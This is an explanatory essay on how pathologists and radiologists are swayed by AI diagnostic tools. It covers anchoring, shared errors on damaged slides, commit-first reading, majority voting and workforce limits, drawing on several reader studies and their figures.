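Suppose an AI reads 1,000 slides that contain cancer and misses 200 of them. A pathologist then reads every slide. If the pathologist judges the slides independently of the AI and misses 5% of those 200, 10 cancers go undetected. If the AI's "no cancer" results sway the pathologist into missing 30% of them, 60 go undetected.

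The same thing can happen without any influence from the AI. A pathologist working alone might miss 50 of the 1,000 cancers. If those 50 are spread evenly, the AI also misses 10 of them, so 10 cancers go undetected. But if 40 of the 50 are on blurred or crushed slides that the AI also gets wrong, 40 go undetected, even though the pathologist's overall error rate is the same. A hospital that knew only the two error rates, 20% for the AI and 5% for the pathologist, couldn't tell which situation it was in.

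### How wrong advice shifts an estimate

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 small images. Laboratories need this figure because a DNA test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. At least two weeks later, everyone repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

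The AI's mistakes were real. The team had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images, but many of the test images came from two other collections, one of which showed bowel cancer. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, which the team attributes to differences between the collections. Such differences are a form of distribution shift, as are unfamiliar stains and scanners.

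With the AI, the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, because everyone did the unaided round first.

The team counted advice as harmful when it led an expert to change an estimate from the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing, to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates (7%). In another 29, the advice moved an estimate from the wrong side to the correct one. By this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average.

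The 7% is a share of all AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. An April 2026 commentary in The Pathologist wrongly presents it as the share of initially correct answers that people gave up after wrong advice. That share must be higher, but the original paper doesn't report it. However, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the advice, since people who judge the same image twice often give different numbers, and no group repeated the task without AI for comparison.

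Most of the AI's influence was more gradual and came through anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has been shown. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. An expert who first said 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would therefore end up at roughly 29%, on the other side of the 25% line. Averaging is sensible when two estimates are equally good, but the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less far.

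The countdown raised the weight given to the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful changes of answer were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in each condition. The wrong answers were further from the truth under time pressure (28 percentage points, against 19 without it), but the cases were so few and the spread so wide that this difference could easily be due to chance.

Experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI. Experts who had been confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it less, though this association was weaker. People who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Confidence also rose when the AI was present, so a reviewer's certainty is a poor sign that the review was independent.

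*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper apparently based on the same experiment, looked at cases where the expert had already been wrong. It found that when the AI's advice matched their mistake, experts stayed closer to that advice and became more confident. A pathologist who has mistaken a floater for the patient's cancer could be falsely reassured in the same way by a model that made the same mistake.

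A pathologist can usually recognise a piece of bladder in a prostate biopsy, but nobody can check "35% tumour cells" at a glance. The 7% is therefore not an estimate of how often pathologists would accept a false alarm from a floater. It may be a better guide to tasks where the AI reports a quantity, such as the age of a placenta.

### When a diagnostic model is wrong

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 lung cases with and without a model called PulmoFoundation, with four weeks between the two rounds. The pathologists' accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it.

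The model's answer was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 AI-assisted reads, which would correspond to 15 difficult cases if all eight pathologists saw the same answers. The pathologists corrected the model in 26 of these reads and gave the same wrong answer in 93. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without the AI and switched to the wrong answer.

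These figures imply that the pathologists, working alone, got at least 81 of the 120 reads (68%) wrong, compared with 17% of all reads. The model's errors were therefore concentrated in cases that people also found hard. At most 39 of the 120 reads were right without AI, and 12 of those changed to the model's wrong answer, so pathologists who were right alone switched at least 31% of the time.

Guo and colleagues report the 12 switches as 0.2% of all reads, which is a fair measure of the harm in their trial, where the model was seldom wrong. The 31% figure is more relevant to a batch of slides that misleads the model, although it comes from very few cases.

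Other studies have found similar rates. In *iSight* (2026), a study of antibody stains, pathologists who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 18% to 34% of the time, depending on the question and the image collection. These figures include cases where the AI was right.

*Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani et al., 2020) describes an older experiment in which 11 pathologists classified 80 slides as one of two kinds of liver cancer. According to a 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 4.3, and wrong advice multiplied them by 0.25. For a pathologist who is normally right nine times in ten, wrong advice would lower those odds from 9 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, raising the error rate from 10% to about 30%. The invented 30% in the earlier example is therefore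 plausible.

### Missed cancers on damaged slides

The closest test of artefacts is a French study, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025). Eight pathologists graded 115 throat biopsies with and without an attention-pooling model. The slides ranged from normal lining through low-grade and high-grade dysplasia, which are precancerous changes, to invasive cancer. When they used the model, the pathologists saw its answer, a confidence score and a heat map.

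The model helped overall. With it, pathologists recognised 89% of cancers, up from 83%, so misses fell from about 54 to 35 in 312 reads of cancer slides.

The published figures imply that the model itself missed six of the 39 cancer slides. Four had been cut at an angle that made the tissue hard to interpret, one had crushed tissue, and one had an unusual cancer growing beneath a normal surface. These slides account for 48 of the AI-assisted reads:

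| Cancer slides | AI-assisted reads | Missed by the pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| Model correct (33 slides) | 264 | about 16 (6%) |
| Model wrong (6 slides) | 48 | 19 (40%) |

If the two made unrelated mistakes, the percentages would be about the same.

In about 14 of the 19 misses that pathologists shared with the model, as the paper appears to count them, the same pathologist also missed the cancer without AI. In the other five or so, the pathologist found it without AI. As in the lung trial, most shared errors came from the difficulty of the slide and a minority from the AI's influence.

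The pathologists did much better at catching the model's false alarms. The model misclassified three cases of high-grade dysplasia as cancer, two of them with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three. Three cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference makes sense, since only a false alarm prompts a closer look.

How often a pathologist and an AI tool make the same mistake probably depends on what is wrong with the slide. Crushing, blur and bad cutting angles remove information that both need. Foreign tissue and unusual stains usually leave the patient's own tissue readable. Review should therefore work best against obvious foreign tissue and odd colours, provided that the pathologist reads the slide, and worst against faults that remove information. It should also work poorly against floaters that look like the specimen, because they can mislead both the pathologist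 and the tool.

Evidence from radiology suggests that reviewers may miss cancers when AI does. In a 2026 study of breast X-rays, readers' median sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points when the AI wrongly reported no cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking also showed fewer fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the test set was small, with 60 cases, including 14 in which the AI wrongly reported no cancer.

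Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists sorted breast X-rays into standard categories. When the suggested category was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% in the least experienced group and from 82% to 46% in the most experienced. The staged suggestions were always right for the first ten cases, to build trust, and then wrong in 12 of the next 40. A product that hospitals use should be wrong less often, but a long run of good results could also make people trust it more.

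Heat maps may make an AI tool's errors harder for a reviewer to catch. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six radiologists read 200 breast X-rays alone, with AI, and with AI plus heat maps. It reports that an explanation could make a wrong result more persuasive.

### Making the review more independent

The most direct remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the reader has recorded their own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, while the other eight saw them only after recording their own, which they could then change.

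Readers who committed to an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI. When the AI flagged a finding, they reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the other readers. The next table shows accuracy on findings that experts usually agree on.

| | AI visible from the start | Reader commits first |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. At face value, the results imply that committing first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. The margins of error are too wide to trust that exact figure, and accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. The results still suggest reserving the independent first read for slides where the AI is likely to fail, such as those that a quality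 check has flagged, though nobody seems to have tried this.

The readers who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice later revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. Sticking to a first answer protects readers from bad advice but also keeps them from benefiting from good advice.

Reading independently first took no extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. In the prostate study by Browning and colleagues, one hospital stopped its independent first read because of delays, but those delays therefore probably came more from the paperwork than from the order of reading.

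A first read can only prevent errors that come from the AI's influence. These made up 12 of the 93 shared errors in the lung trial and about five of 19 in the throat study. For the rest, the pathologist needs better evidence, such as a new section cut at a better angle or from another depth in the block, or a colleague's opinion.

Some AI tools are designed to make people think before they accept advice, for example by showing the AI's answer only on request or after a delay. Fogliato and colleagues cite experiments in which such designs improved decisions and reduced reliance on the AI, but took more time. Rosbach and colleagues suggest testing such designs in pathology.

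A confidence score seems too weak a warning. All six cancers that the throat model missed had low scores, but the less experienced pathologists followed its answers anyway. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose a pop-up alert but haven't tested it. An alert wouldn't help with foreign tissue that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

Several pathologists can vote on each slide, as the title of *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) suggests. If wrong AI advice independently sways each of three pathologists 30% of the time, it sways the majority about 22% of the time. In the earlier example, voting would leave 43 cancers undetected instead of 60, but would take three times the work. The gain would be smaller on slides that are hard for everyone, because the three would tend to be wrong together.

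### Are there enough pathologists?

The most practical objection is that there aren't enough pathologists to recheck everything. Irmakci and colleagues, who ran the Northwestern contamination experiment, write that "we need (really truly need) AI" because fewer pathologists have to handle more specimens. They call it self-defeating to add people to screen slides before the model analyses them. But they still want pathologists, who already know how to recognise contaminants, to keep making the clinical decisions.

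These positions are compatible if the review is part of the reading that a pathologist does anyway. Oversight then adds little work, but the AI also saves less time. In the lung trial, the median time per case fell from 95 seconds to 76, so AI can save some time even when a pathologist reads every case. The trial doesn't show whether the pathologists decided faster, which would be safe on a contaminated slide, or looked at less of the tissue, which would not.

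Hospitals will be tempted to save more by cutting back on review. Guo and colleagues propose that when their model is confident that a biopsy is malignant, one pathologist should sign the report without a second pathologist's review. In 250 consecutive biopsies, this would have applied to 172, all of which were malignant. But the team chose the confidence cut-off using the same 250 patients, and even with no errors in 172 cases, the true error rate could be almost 2%. A fragment of another patient's cancer on the slide could lead the model to a confident malignant result, and a second pathologist might notice the mistake if the first missed it.

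Another way to stretch the workforce is to give the review to someone other than a pathologist. *Rapid and Efficient Screening of Helicobacter pylori in Gastric Samples* reports that a technician and a biotechnologist with basic training and an AI tool detected stomach bacteria as well and as quickly as a trainee pathologist. This may be fine for finding bacteria, but it would undermine the case for oversight of cancer diagnosis, because that case depends on the reviewer knowing what tissue from other organs looks like.

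### Are pathologists accurate enough to overrule the model?

Pathologists also disagree with one another and make mistakes. In the lung trial, agreement among the eight pathologists was only moderate without AI. When they had the model's help, its displayed answer was right in 97.7% of reads. They corrected 26 of its errors but gave a wrong diagnosis in roughly 340 reads where its answer was right, so accepting every answer would have produced fewer errors on those cases than reviewing them did.

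This result is a strong objection to the idea that human review always adds accuracy, but a weaker one to having pathologists oversee bad slides. The trial took place at a single hospital that had also supplied slides for training the model, so the model should have done well there. The case for oversight rests on unusual slides, where the model's normal accuracy no longer applies. Still, the result does mean that pathologists should overrule a model for a reason they can name, such as a fragment that doesn't belong or an area out of focus, and not merely because their impression differs.

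### Will reviewers lose the skill?

People who rely on AI for years may get worse at reading slides without it. In pathology, this is still mostly a concern rather than a measured effect. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* lists loss of skill among the risks of AI-assisted reading and recommends periodically testing unaided performance.

Trainees are the biggest concern because they may never develop the skill. Less experienced readers relied more on AI in the tumour-cell experiment, the throat study and Dratsch's experiment. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues found that a written guide and a video tutorial were not enough to prevent this. They want pathology courses to teach how AI fails, but they couldn't show that such teaching works, because that would require following trainees for years.

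### Could a broader model replace the reviewer?

The last objection, which has some support, is that better models may recognise foreign tissue themselves. PulmoFoundation and four general pathology foundation models all perfectly separated cancers that began in the lung from cancers that had spread there from the bowel, breast, liver or kidney. The pathologists in the trial scored 80% on the same kind of question without AI and 89% with it. For tumours that look little like the organ they came from, a model may be better than a pathologist at detecting that the tissue isn't from the lung.

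The perfect scores came from one hospital's slides, so they may not hold elsewhere. The models were also trained specifically to assess whole biopsies, which is easier than finding a 1 mm fragment that nobody has asked about. A model could flag a piece of tissue that looks like bowel, but it couldn't distinguish a bowel cancer that has spread to the lung from a floater that looks the same, so someone would still have to find out whose tissue it was.
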